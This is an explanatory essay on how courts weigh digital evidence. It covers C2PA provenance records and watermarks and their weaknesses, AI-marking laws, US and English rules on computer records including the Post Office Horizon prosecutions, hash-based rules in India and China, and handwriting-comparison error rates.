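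*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that certification still relied largely on self-report and that nobody examined a product's source code or how it worked. The group, which includes a researcher from the U.S. National Security Agency, concluded that the standard was promising but not yet fit for uses such as legal evidence. A place on the list is therefore stronger evidence that a company has promised to follow the rules than that it follows them.

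### What a valid record does not prove

In its explainer, the coalition warns that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". For example, the landlord could have kicked in the door himself and then photographed it with a phone that signed the picture correctly.

He could also photograph a screen showing a generated picture of a broken door. The phone would sign that photograph too, and most of the assertions would be accurate, because the phone did take a picture at that time and place. *Signing Right Away* (2025) calls the general problem "garbage in, gospel out", meaning that signing software certifies whatever data it receives. The specification includes an assertion for a depth map, which records how far away each part of a scene was. A screen should appear in it as a flat surface, which would help reveal the substitution, but a photograph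 can have a valid record without a depth map.

The time in the record usually comes from the device's clock, which may be wrong. An outside time-stamp is better evidence, but it proves only that the signature existed by a certain time. If a photograph of the door has a stamp from March 2026, the landlord could still have taken it in February and had it signed later, but could not have made it with a tool released after March. In the New York case over stolen camera footage, a trusted time-stamp from 2019 would have settled whether the clips existed then.

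Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace the time-stamp in a manifest without the validator noticing. An honest time-stamping service stamps only the present time, so a replacement from one should make a file look newer than it is. The weakness therefore matters less for proving that a file is old than for proving that someone made it on a particular day.

Location data is less secure. The standard allows a device to leave parts of a file out of the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the location data, and when Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph, a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The specification has a code for reporting that the hash leaves out extra parts of the file, so an expert who reads the full results, rather than the summary on the screen, may see that something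 was unprotected.

### Why an unsigned file is not suspect

The absence of a record proves very little today, but this could change as more devices sign their files. Suppose that 95 of every 100 disputed videos are genuine, and that one fake in a thousand somehow carries a record that a validator accepts. (These numbers are invented.)

| Share of genuine videos that carry a record | Chance that a video without one is genuine |
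|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 66% |

A missing record is little evidence of forgery when hardly anyone signs their videos, but it becomes stronger evidence as more people do. An honest person with an old phone can then look like a forger, although nothing about the video has changed. The 66% figure is correct for a video drawn at random but wrong for one from a phone that cannot sign. No genuine video from that phone has a record, so the figure should stay at 95%. A forger could claim to have used an old phone, but the court can ask to see it.

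The explainer's first answer on whether to distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe". It then gives a better answer, that nobody should draw a conclusion from the missing record alone.

### When records have failed

Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode that let it sign pictures it had not taken. He first used a photograph of a screenshot. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued.

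Revoking a certificate protects people only if validators check for the revocation. The coalition's software could do this, but PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. The specification allows a validator to skip the check and classes the omission as informational, not as a failure. Golaszewski and colleagues write that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, yet months later Adobe's tool still reported the signature on the AI image as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, but did not mention the revocation. Two parties in a lawsuit could therefore have presented honest but contradictory results.

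Honest photographers were affected too, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing images no longer proved provenance. Someone who had photographed a car crash that week would have lost the provenance record for those photos because of a stranger's discovery.

Records can also expire. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A trusted time-stamp is supposed to prevent this by showing that the certificate was still in force when the file was signed, but not every record has one. Lawsuits often last longer than a year, so a party with a signed file should run the check early and keep the full result.

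Most often, the record is lost. Goedecke, a blogger, reports that sending a picture as a Facebook message and then downloading it removes the manifest. Platforms make smaller copies of what people upload, and manifests add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a company that stores billions of pictures. Anyone can also remove a record on purpose.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that ordinary offline cameras and recorders cannot give high-confidence provenance results unless their hardware has a protected area for signing. Current phones are more secure, while home computers are less secure because their owners can change almost any program on them. Companies that generate images in their own data centres can protect their signing keys well. The label "AI made this" may therefore be more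 reliable than the label "a camera took this", which is the one a party offering a genuine recording needs.

### Watermarks as a second layer

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that software can read but people do not notice. Because it is part of the picture or sound, it usually survives when a platform deletes the manifest. It can contain a message, such as a statement that an AI system made the image, or an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the missing manifest.

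In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested how provenance records and watermarks fit together. They generated 500 images and added a 256-bit watermark to each with Meta's Meta Seal tools. Their detector counted the watermark as present if at least 192 of the 256 bits (75%) were correct. If an unmarked image gave random bits, like coin tosses, the chance of 192 or more matches would be well under one in a trillion.

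The researchers then signed the watermarked, AI-generated images with manifests that mentioned an ordinary edit but left out the AI origin. The manifest and the watermark each passed its own check, although the manifest suggested a human editor and the watermark an AI system. This did not require breaking any cryptography, only an omission that the researchers say the specification permits. They had made their own certificate, so a validator using the official trust list would have reported these manifests as valid but not trusted. The same contradiction could appear with a trusted certificate if an approved program did not record where its source image came from.

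This problem is easy to fix in principle. A program that read both layers correctly sorted all 3,500 test images, including copies that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. But the researchers knew which watermark to look for, which a court would not.

According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the federal evidence committee in October 2026 that each company uses its own watermark and that there is no universal reader. Google designed SynthID and Meta designed Meta Seal for their own systems, so a reader for one cannot be expected to find the other. Sharing the readers freely would also be a security risk, because someone with unlimited access to one can keep altering a picture until the reader no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues therefore distinguish between private watermarks, which only a company's staff can read, restricted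 ones, which chosen partners such as journalists can read, and public ones.

The absence of a SynthID mark is weak evidence that Google's systems did not make a file, and it is no evidence about Meta's. Young and colleagues also cite researchers who removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. The presence of a mark is better evidence but not conclusive, because someone could add an AI mark to a genuine recording to discredit it, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. This might attract a defendant who wanted to use the deepfake defence. An examiner can check for it by looking for an older copy of the recording without the mark.

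### How many files carry a record

Young and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, devices that supported signing included the Google Pixel 10, the Nikon Z6 III, the Leica M11-P and two professional Canon cameras. Sony had added it through camera software. Most of these are expensive cameras that few crime victims or tenants own, and the Pixel is one of many phone brands.

The coalition announced in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. The 6,000 figure counts organisations, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary file has a record.

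IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives a better indication. On this page, the press industry's technical standards body publishes results from an automated survey of images on websites. By 1 July 2026 the survey had analysed 6,845 images and found a manifest in 15 of them, or 0.22%. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 came from the IPTC's own website.

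OpenAI had issued six of the signatures, the IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None of the signers was a camera or phone manufacturer, although an Adobe record could include a camera's record as an ingredient. In this sample, the standard was used more often to label AI and edited images than to vouch for photographs. But the sample is small and comes from websites, whereas most court evidence comes from phones.

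### Laws that require marks

Laws on AI-generated content may raise these numbers. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment gave older systems until 2 December, which has just passed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

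Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains that a voluntary code of practice from June 2026 gives practical guidance on marking for companies that provide AI systems and on labelling for those that use them to publish deepfakes. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that content already in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark. A court should therefore not draw any inference from the lack of a mark on an image from July.

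California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, amended by AB 853) goes further by also covering platforms and cameras. The California dates below come from Young and colleagues in January 2026, when the legislature was still considering amendments.

| Starts | Law | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new generative AI systems | Mark output so that software can detect it |
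| August 2026 | California | Providers of generative AI systems | Put a hidden mark in all output, offer users a visible one, and publish a checking tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Mark output so that software can detect it |
| January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where feasible, and show it to users |
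| January 2027 | California | Sites that host AI systems for others | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the marks |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

The public checking tool may be the most useful part for people without lawyers. A tenant who suspects that the landlord's picture came from a particular company's system could upload it and find out for free. The duty on platforms would deal with the stripping of provenance records, at least on the largest sites, but Young and colleagues think its wording may lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata as if it were reliable.

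California's law calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that this is achievable, since beginners can remove visible marks and skilled people can remove invisible ones. Microsoft is one of the companies the law would bind, but the research on removal supports this doubt. The laws also do little about a forger who runs an open model at home and turns the marking off, though they will catch careless fakes, which may well be most of them.

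### Three ways a court could use a record

It is unclear whether any court has ruled on a Content Credential, and none of the disputes in the earlier sections seems to have involved one. But existing American rules allow for these records.

A party could offer a certificate from a technician in place of live testimony, as Rule 902(13) and (14) allow for computer output and copied data. The technician would state which validator she used, which trust list it relied on, whether it checked for revocation, and what it reported. This would be inexpensive and reasonable, but the certificate would cover only the check, not what was in front of the lens, so a judge who reads "authenticated" on it should ask exactly what the technician authenticated.

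A court could also treat the record as one circumstance among several under Rule 901(b)(4). In *State v. Amyda*, for example, a forger with photographs could have copied all four details that the woman recognised. If the video had also carried a trusted record from a phone, the forger would have had to film a screen or defeat the phone's security as well. The record would also have given the model, which would have narrowed the search for the phone. A record used this way adds evidence that the forger does not control, and a weakness in it does not decide the case. A missing record has no evidential weight unless the device would normally have made one.

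The coalition's explainer describes a hypothetical human rights defender who films police violence and sends the signed footage to an organisation, which removes the defender's identity before the case reaches court. The coalition expects verification to make the court more likely to admit the footage, and it probably would, especially if there is no eyewitness. But although the court could trust the file's history, it would have nobody to cross-examine about the minutes before and after the recording.

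In the most ambitious use, courts would presume that a signed recording is genuine until someone brought evidence against it. A narrow version has a precedent in the EU's eIDAS regulation, under which courts presume the accuracy of the date and time on a qualified electronic time-stamp, meaning one from a provider that meets the regulation's standards.

### The case for a presumption

The best argument for a presumption is that it would protect people with genuine recordings. A woman who films an assault may face a defendant who claims, without evidence, that the video is a deepfake. Under a presumption, he would have to produce evidence, and she would not have to pay $5,000 for an examiner. Young and colleagues even say that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real recording is fake.

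A presumption would also give manufacturers a reason to add signing to ordinary phones, and people a reason to turn it on. It would save time in the many cases where nobody seriously doubts a photograph. The objecting party could still win with specific evidence, such as a neighbour's footage showing the door intact at the time given in the provenance record.

The safety of this rule depends on what the court presumes. If it presumes that a certain model of device signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected parts since, a forger needs a stolen key or a flaw like Nikon's to defeat the rule, which amounts to corrupting a source outside his control. The rule would weaken when a flaw appeared, but it would hold most of the time. If the court presumes that the scene happened, a forger can defeat the rule by photographing a screen, and the rule fails the test from the first section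 whenever the opponent can't afford to show the trick. The wording of a presumption would therefore matter a great deal, and "authentic" is too vague.

### The case against

The presumption would first benefit people with new or expensive equipment. A police force can buy body cameras that sign their footage, while a bystander has whatever phone she is carrying. If the two recordings conflicted, the police footage would be presumed genuine, while the bystander would need a witness to vouch for her unsigned file. A legislature should forbid courts from drawing any conclusion from a missing record, though jurors would still notice which side had an official-looking record.

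A provenance record can also compromise a witness's privacy by revealing when and where she stood and what phone she used, which may be dangerous if she filmed a gang or a government. The standard does not require a name and allows people to remove such details, but a witness who knows that courts favour complete records has a reason to leave those details in. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that products may override the standard's privacy guidance, and that the coalition's own study of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

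A presumption would also give legal effect to a list that a coalition of technology companies maintains, and to each manufacturer's decisions to issue or withdraw certificates. Brinsa argues that when a file alone cannot show that it is authentic, whoever holds its history gains power. Nikon had good reasons for cancelling its certificates, but it did so by email, without a hearing. If a presumption had depended on those certificates, the email would have changed the evidence in any case that relied on a photograph signed with them.

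Finally, the opponent may not know how to object. The tenant would need to know that "valid" does not mean "trusted", that his validator may not have checked for revocation, and that the hash may not cover the location. A company with a forensic consultant can check all this in an afternoon, but the tenant is more likely to see a green tick and give up. The English notice and the Texas deadline have the same weakness when one side has no lawyer.

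These objections seem strong enough to rule out a presumption for now, particularly while approved validators can disagree about the same picture. Courts could reconsider if independent auditors tested products, validators had to check for revocation, and common phones signed pictures by default. Even then, anyone relying on the presumption should have to hand over the original signed file along with the edited one, because the tenant can check an original himself in a minute or two.

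## Relying on computer records and logs

The tenant can check a signed photograph himself because the file contains its own history. Most computer records that reach a court contain no such history. They are lines from a database, such as a bank's list of transfers, a shop's till records or the messages on a phone. Someone has usually exported them and printed a few pages.

### How a log becomes evidence

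Suppose the landlord also wants to prove that the tenant was in the building when someone kicked in the door. The electronic lock at the front entrance reads the number of a resident's key fob, and a controller stores the number with the time on its own clock. Software then adds the name listed for that number in a table of residents. The building manager exports that evening's entries to a spreadsheet and prints the line that shows the tenant arriving at 21:52.

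Each step can introduce a mistake. The clock may be an hour out after the switch to summer time, or the table may still list someone who moved away. The manager can type over any cell in the spreadsheet. Even a perfect log would show only that someone used the fob at the door, and the tenant may have lent it to a friend.

Under Federal Rule 901(b)(9), the landlord can authenticate the printout with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The manager might explain how the lock works, say that she checks its clock every month, and show that its entries for the cleaners match their shifts. The other examples in Rule 901(b) require only evidence that an item is what the proponent says it is. This one also requires evidence of accuracy, so a genuine export from a lock with a bad clock could fail it.

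Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying in court. An engineer from the lock company could certify how the system records entries and that it does so accurately. Under Rule 902(14), a technician who copies the manager's database can certify that the hash of the copy matches the hash of the original. Under either rule, the landlord must give the tenant written notice and let him inspect the record and the certificate in time to challenge them.

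The engineer's certificate covers how the system normally works, not what the manager did to the spreadsheet. The technician's certificate covers only the copying, so it would not reveal an entry that the manager had changed beforehand. The note to Rule 902(13) acknowledges that a certificate is limited and that the other side can still argue that the output is unreliable. If the manager cannot edit the controller on the wall, the landlord would do better to have the technician copy that instead.

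### Nineteen opinions

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, examines how often federal courts discuss the rule. A search of two legal databases found 19 opinions that did so between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026.

| What the study counted | Opinions, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Civil cases | 12 |
| Criminal cases | 7 |
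| Evidence admissible, or potentially so | 12 |
| Evidence that the court excluded or should have excluded | 7 |
| The court named the rule as a suitable method | 10 |
| The opponent brought up the rule | 8 |
| The proponent used the rule | 2 |
| The opinion also mentioned a witness with knowledge | 13 |

The three rows on how the rule came up add to 20, so at least one opinion appears in more than one row. Three of the opinions came from appeals courts and the rest from district courts.

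The study responds to a proposal by Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor who wants to repeal the rule because he considers accuracy a matter for the rules on expert evidence. Daniel Capra, the federal committee's reporter, agreed that the rule was a poor fit but worried that courts might need it for simple machines such as electric scales. None of the 19 cases involved such a machine, and almost all concerned phones, computers, vehicle trackers and similar devices. The proponent had not relied on the rule in 17 cases, and in 10 of those the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible.

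These counts are too small and skewed to show how often lawyers use the rule, so the individual cases are more informative. Judges rarely write an opinion about a log that both sides accept, and the essay notes that scales may be missing because nobody argues about them.

In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors in New York wanted to use spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, which someone had allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets as a group because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their "origins or reliability". Capra has noted that the judge arguably treated a question of reliability as one of authenticity. That may be right as doctrine, but the judge was right to ask about origins and reliability, because anyone can type a spreadsheet of messages, and a certificate from the person who prepared it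 covers only that preparation.

The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Gafford* (2025). It accepted testimony from a witness who had used an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to follow missing mail, although she did not know how the device worked internally. This seems safe enough, because an AirTag's location comes from the phones of passing strangers, which she did not control.

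The essay concludes that Rule 901(b)(9) should probably stay for now. Under a draft Rule 707, judges would test the reliability of AI output, but if a lay witness presents ordinary computer data, Rule 901(b)(9) may be the only rule under which a judge asks whether the data are accurate. However, proponents can avoid that question by calling a witness with knowledge, and they often do.

### The English presumption

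In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a prosecutor who offered a computer printout as evidence of a fact to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the printout. The prosecutor also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think the printout inaccurate because of improper use of the computer.

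This was less demanding than it sounds, because the House of Lords held in *R v Shephard* (1993) that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could supply the proof. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by incorrect data entry.

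Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000 English courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been, in which case the party relying on the record must prove that it was. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, traces the presumption to older law on mechanical instruments. A faulty speedometer will probably still read wrongly when someone tests it the next day, but software can be right a hundred thousand times and then fail on a rare combination of events that is hard to repeat.

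### The Post Office prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. It could bring these prosecutions without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

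Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In a fault named after Dalmellington, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, so a branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted in cases based on Horizon between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). The government's benefits department brought some of these cases, prosecuting about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department's review of its prosecutions was still moving slowly in July.

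Prosecutors accused Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of the system's data, but the trial went ahead in 2010. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption because they were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants.

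In a case brought by 555 people against the Post Office, a High Court judge found in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more.

Lord Beamish told the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He also described Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran on floppy disks. He thought fewer than 30 people had convictions linked to it, and said the Post Office was opposing the first of their appeals.

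### Who can see inside the system

The presumption no longer applies once there is evidence of a fault. Fujitsu had that evidence in its records of errors and software changes, and the Post Office could ask for it. A subpostmaster had only a screen, a printer and a total that looked wrong. Here the presumption fails the test in the first section, because courts accepted the log alone and the people who had to challenge it could not get the evidence to do so.

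High reliability does not cure this. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce an account every month, and the software invents a shortfall in only one account in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If 12 real thefts also show up each year, half of all shortfalls are false, although the computer is right 99.99% of the time. The accounts that reach court are a selection of the strangest ones, and a presumption drawn from how computers usually behave does not fit them. (The numbers are invented, and a real investigator would look for other signs of theft, as the Post Office often should have.)

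The same presumption does much less harm when someone independent has checked the machine. English police can use only breath-testing machines of a type the government has approved, and the machine tests itself against a known sample each time. A phone company's call log is also fairly safe to rely on, since neither the prosecutor nor the defendant usually controls the company. Horizon had neither safeguard, and the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator, often the prosecutor, and the customer of the company that ran the system.

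A better rule could require anyone who relies on their own system's output to hand over its fault reports, its history of changes and a list of who could edit the data, or lose the presumption. This would take little work, because the party already has these records or ought to. The rule would not help against a party that hides them. *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, in National Technology News, reports a related point from the government, that changing the presumption would not stop someone from misleading a court. But a specific duty to disclose would make hiding records easier to prove and punish.

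### Reform in 2026

From January to April 2025, the ministry asked for views on the presumption. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, proposed scrutinising some kinds of system more closely than others and placing a burden of proof on the prosecution. No reform had followed by early 2026, when peers took up the question in the Victims and Courts Bill.

According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in February. Her March amendment, which was better, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A subpostmaster would then have had to object, but not to find the fault first. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported conditions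 on admissibility and connected them with AI and deepfakes.

She withdrew the amendment on 10 March, after the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, told peers that a letter from the minister said France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols. Those countries' criminal processes "have not ground to a halt", he said, according to Parallel Parliament.

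The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that the computer worked. Such proof would be needed in a great many speeding prosecutions, for example, even though most drivers do not dispute the camera. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers.

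Those drafts concern compliance with existing hearsay law, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. If a machine's output depends on information from a person, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate. Strict enforcement would make a prosecutor prove that what the subpostmaster typed was accurate, but the presumption would still apply to the calculation that followed. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay rules. Neither the Bill nor that summer's rules had therefore removed the presumption.

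The ministry wants any reform to cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and to exclude what a device "merely captured or recorded", such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports from software that extracts data from phones. This boundary makes sense for accounting faults but is less clear for phone extraction software, which has to interpret the data it finds. In 2021 the messaging company Signal reported flaws in one widely used extraction product that would let a file on a phone alter the report.

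The excluded items are also the easiest to invent. Even a complete repeal of the presumption would do little about that, because someone can create a fake on a phone that works properly. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a record without access to the system that produced it, and warned that trusting computer output in an age of deepfakes creates distrust in the law.

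### Technical proof in India and China

India kept the requirement that England dropped and added a requirement to provide a hash. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the 2023 evidence statute that took effect in July 2024, requires a party who submits an electronic record to attach a two-part certificate. In one part, the person responsible for the device gives its make and serial number, states that it was working properly, and enters the record's hash and the method used to compute it, such as SHA-256. An expert signs the other part.

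The hash identifies the file the certificate covers, so the court can detect if someone swaps the file later. This is useful when a case takes ten years and the evidence passes through several police stores and court offices. But the parties usually compute the hash when they prepare the certificate, which may be long after the event, so an expert can honestly confirm the hash of a file that someone fabricated the week before.

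The person responsible for the device takes a risk by signing a false statement, as a dishonest notary does. The expert's signature adds expense, which a police force with its own laboratory can afford more easily than a tenant with a photograph. The rule therefore controls tampering after certification well but fabrication before it poorly, and honest people bear the added expense.

Article 16 of the *Online Litigation Rules* of China's Supreme People's Court, in force since August 2021, covers data whose hash a party has recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. If the hash still matches, a court may find that nobody has tampered with the data since the recording, unless there is enough evidence to the contrary.

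Under article 18, if the other side argues that the data were already false before they were recorded, and offers evidence or explains its reasons, the court must examine the point. It can ask the party who offered the data to prove that they were genuine, or to explain where they came from and how a system generated and stored them. If that party can do neither, and nothing else corroborates the data, the court will not accept them as authentic. Article 17 also lets the court examine the recording service, including whether the party has an interest in it.

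This is the best of the rules described here because it gives the hash the weight it deserves. The opponent has to object, but giving a reason is enough to start the inquiry and costs much less than an expert's report.

A Chinese court had accepted blockchain evidence before these rules existed. In a 2018 copyright case in Hangzhou, the evidence was a web page that had republished an article without permission. An outside service captured the page and recorded the hash on a blockchain, so the claimant never had sole control of the file before then. If the claimant had recorded its own screenshot, the blockchain entry would have looked the same but been much weaker evidence.

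### A false chat log with a perfect hash

Suppose the tenant never admitted kicking the door. On 3 March the landlord has a chatbot write a conversation dated 14 February, using some of the tenant's real messages as a guide. In it, the tenant writes that he lost his temper and will pay the $2,000. The landlord saves the conversation as a text file, computes its hash and records the hash on a public blockchain that afternoon. He sues in June.

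| Check in June | Result | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| The file's hash against the recorded hash | They match | Nobody has changed the file since 3 March |
| The date of the blockchain entry | 3 March | The file existed three months before the lawsuit |
| A technician's copy of the landlord's laptop | It matches | The court has an exact copy |
| The tenant's number, nickname and spelling | All correct | The writer knew the tenant or had his messages |

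Every result is true even though the conversation never happened. If 100 landlords with real conversations and 100 with invented ones all recorded hashes of their files, all 200 files would match their hashes. A match is therefore equally likely whether the conversation was real or invented, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the hash should not change anyone's opinion of whether the tenant confessed.

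A juror who hears a technician testify that a blockchain confirmed the file could easily conclude that the conversation in it is real, when the testimony shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. A judge could prevent most of this confusion by having the witness first state the date from which the hash protects the file.

Recording the hash sooner would help a little. If the landlord had recorded it at 22:10 on 14 February, minutes after the supposed confession, he would have had to plan any forgery that night. This was a better safeguard when a forger needed an evening to write a convincing conversation.

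### What free invention changes

Single messages were never hard to fake, so a court that relied on one screenshot was taking a risk even before generative AI existed. Websites have produced imitation chat screenshots for years, and WhatsApp exports conversations as plain text files that any word processor can edit.

The length and consistency of a log used to provide some protection against forgery. Someone inventing 400 messages over eight months had to write each one, keep two people's habits distinct, and get details such as football results and the week the boiler broke right. At a minute per message, that took almost seven hours and left many chances for mistakes. Software can now produce the whole exchange in a few minutes and check it against the real calendar.

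Machine logs can also be faked convincingly. A building manager could ask an AI model for six months of front-door entries, with busy mornings, quiet Sundays and a resident who always comes back for something forgotten. Investigators used to catch invented records partly because people are bad at making up irregular data. That method still catches careless forgers, but a log's natural appearance is now much weaker evidence of where it came from.

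A long log gives the other side more to check. Each of the 400 messages has a time, and if the tenant was on a flight without internet at one of those times, the log is suspect. But someone has to check the messages, which takes much longer than forging them did. It would have been worth comparing the text messages that put the Florida woman in jail for two days with records that neither she nor her former boyfriend controlled.

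### Copies that someone else holds

A log regains its value as evidence when it matches a copy that the person offering the log could not have written. For messages, there are several places to look for such a copy.

| Where to look | What it can confirm | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's phone | Whether the same words are there | The owner may have deleted or altered them |
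| The phone company | Whether texts passed between the two numbers at those times | It usually has no record of the words, and messages sent through internet apps do not appear |
| The app's operator | Which account and device someone used | With end-to-end encryption, the operator cannot read the messages |
| The email provider | The whole email | The account's owner may have deleted it |

Email is easier to check than most chats because many providers automatically add a digital signature to outgoing mail. An examiner who has the full email, rather than a printout, can therefore often detect a change.

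A text log is more likely to be genuine if it matches the phone company's records. The same was true of the recorded threat in the first section, while the hash made no difference. But a forger could keep the times of real texts and change the words. Only the other person's phone or a backup of it would reveal the change, so it's worth comparing both phones whenever the exact words matter.

The tenant has an interest in the outcome, so if the confession is missing from his phone, he may have deleted it. An examiner may be able to tell, because phones typically number messages in sequence and an older backup may still contain the missing one. If the landlord also says he has lost his own phone and has only the text file, the tenant's denial becomes much more convincing.

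Independent copies also reveal unintentional errors. In the Dalmellington fault, a delivery slip for the cash would have shown one transfer of £8,000 where Horizon showed four. A bank transfer is recorded at both banks, and the building's lock may send each log entry to the manufacturer's server, where the manager cannot edit it.

Getting these copies can be difficult. In American civil cases, the federal Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from disclosing the contents of messages in response to a subpoena. Judges usually solve this by ordering the account's owner to download and produce the messages, which works for the parties' own accounts but depends on their honesty. Phone companies can disclose the times and numbers, but they delete those records on their own schedules unless a regulator requires them to keep the records longer. A tenant who receives the landlord's chat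 log in June should ask his phone company in writing that week to preserve the records for February.

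## Accepting a signature, a voice or an identity document

The landlord and the tenant have months to argue about the chat log, but a bank clerk, phone company or county recorder often has only minutes to decide whether someone agreed to something. Usually nobody looks at the evidence again unless that person complains.

### Comparing handwriting

Suppose the landlord also has a signed note in which the tenant promises to pay for the door. A document examiner compares the signature with a dozen that the tenant wrote on cheques and forms, looking at letter shapes, slant, proportions and pen lifts. Nobody signs exactly the same way twice, so she has to judge whether the differences fall within the tenant's normal range.

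Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, tested 86 practising examiners on up to 100 comparisons each. Most of the samples were about half a page long, and the examiners did not know how many of the pairs matched.

| Examiner's answer | When the writer was the same | When the writers were different |
|---|---|---|
| Same writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
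| Probably the same | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably different | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Different writers | 1.1% | 29.6% |

An examiner was therefore about 17 times as likely to answer "same writer" when that was true as when it was false. For "probably the same", the ratio was about 7.

*On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) argues that 3.1% understates the rate of false matches. Leaving out the answers with no conclusion raises the figure to 3.6%, and also counting the wrong "probably" answers would raise it to about 9%. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) responds that examiners say "probably" to convey weaker evidence. A juror can avoid the dispute by asking how often examiners are wrong when they give the answer she heard.

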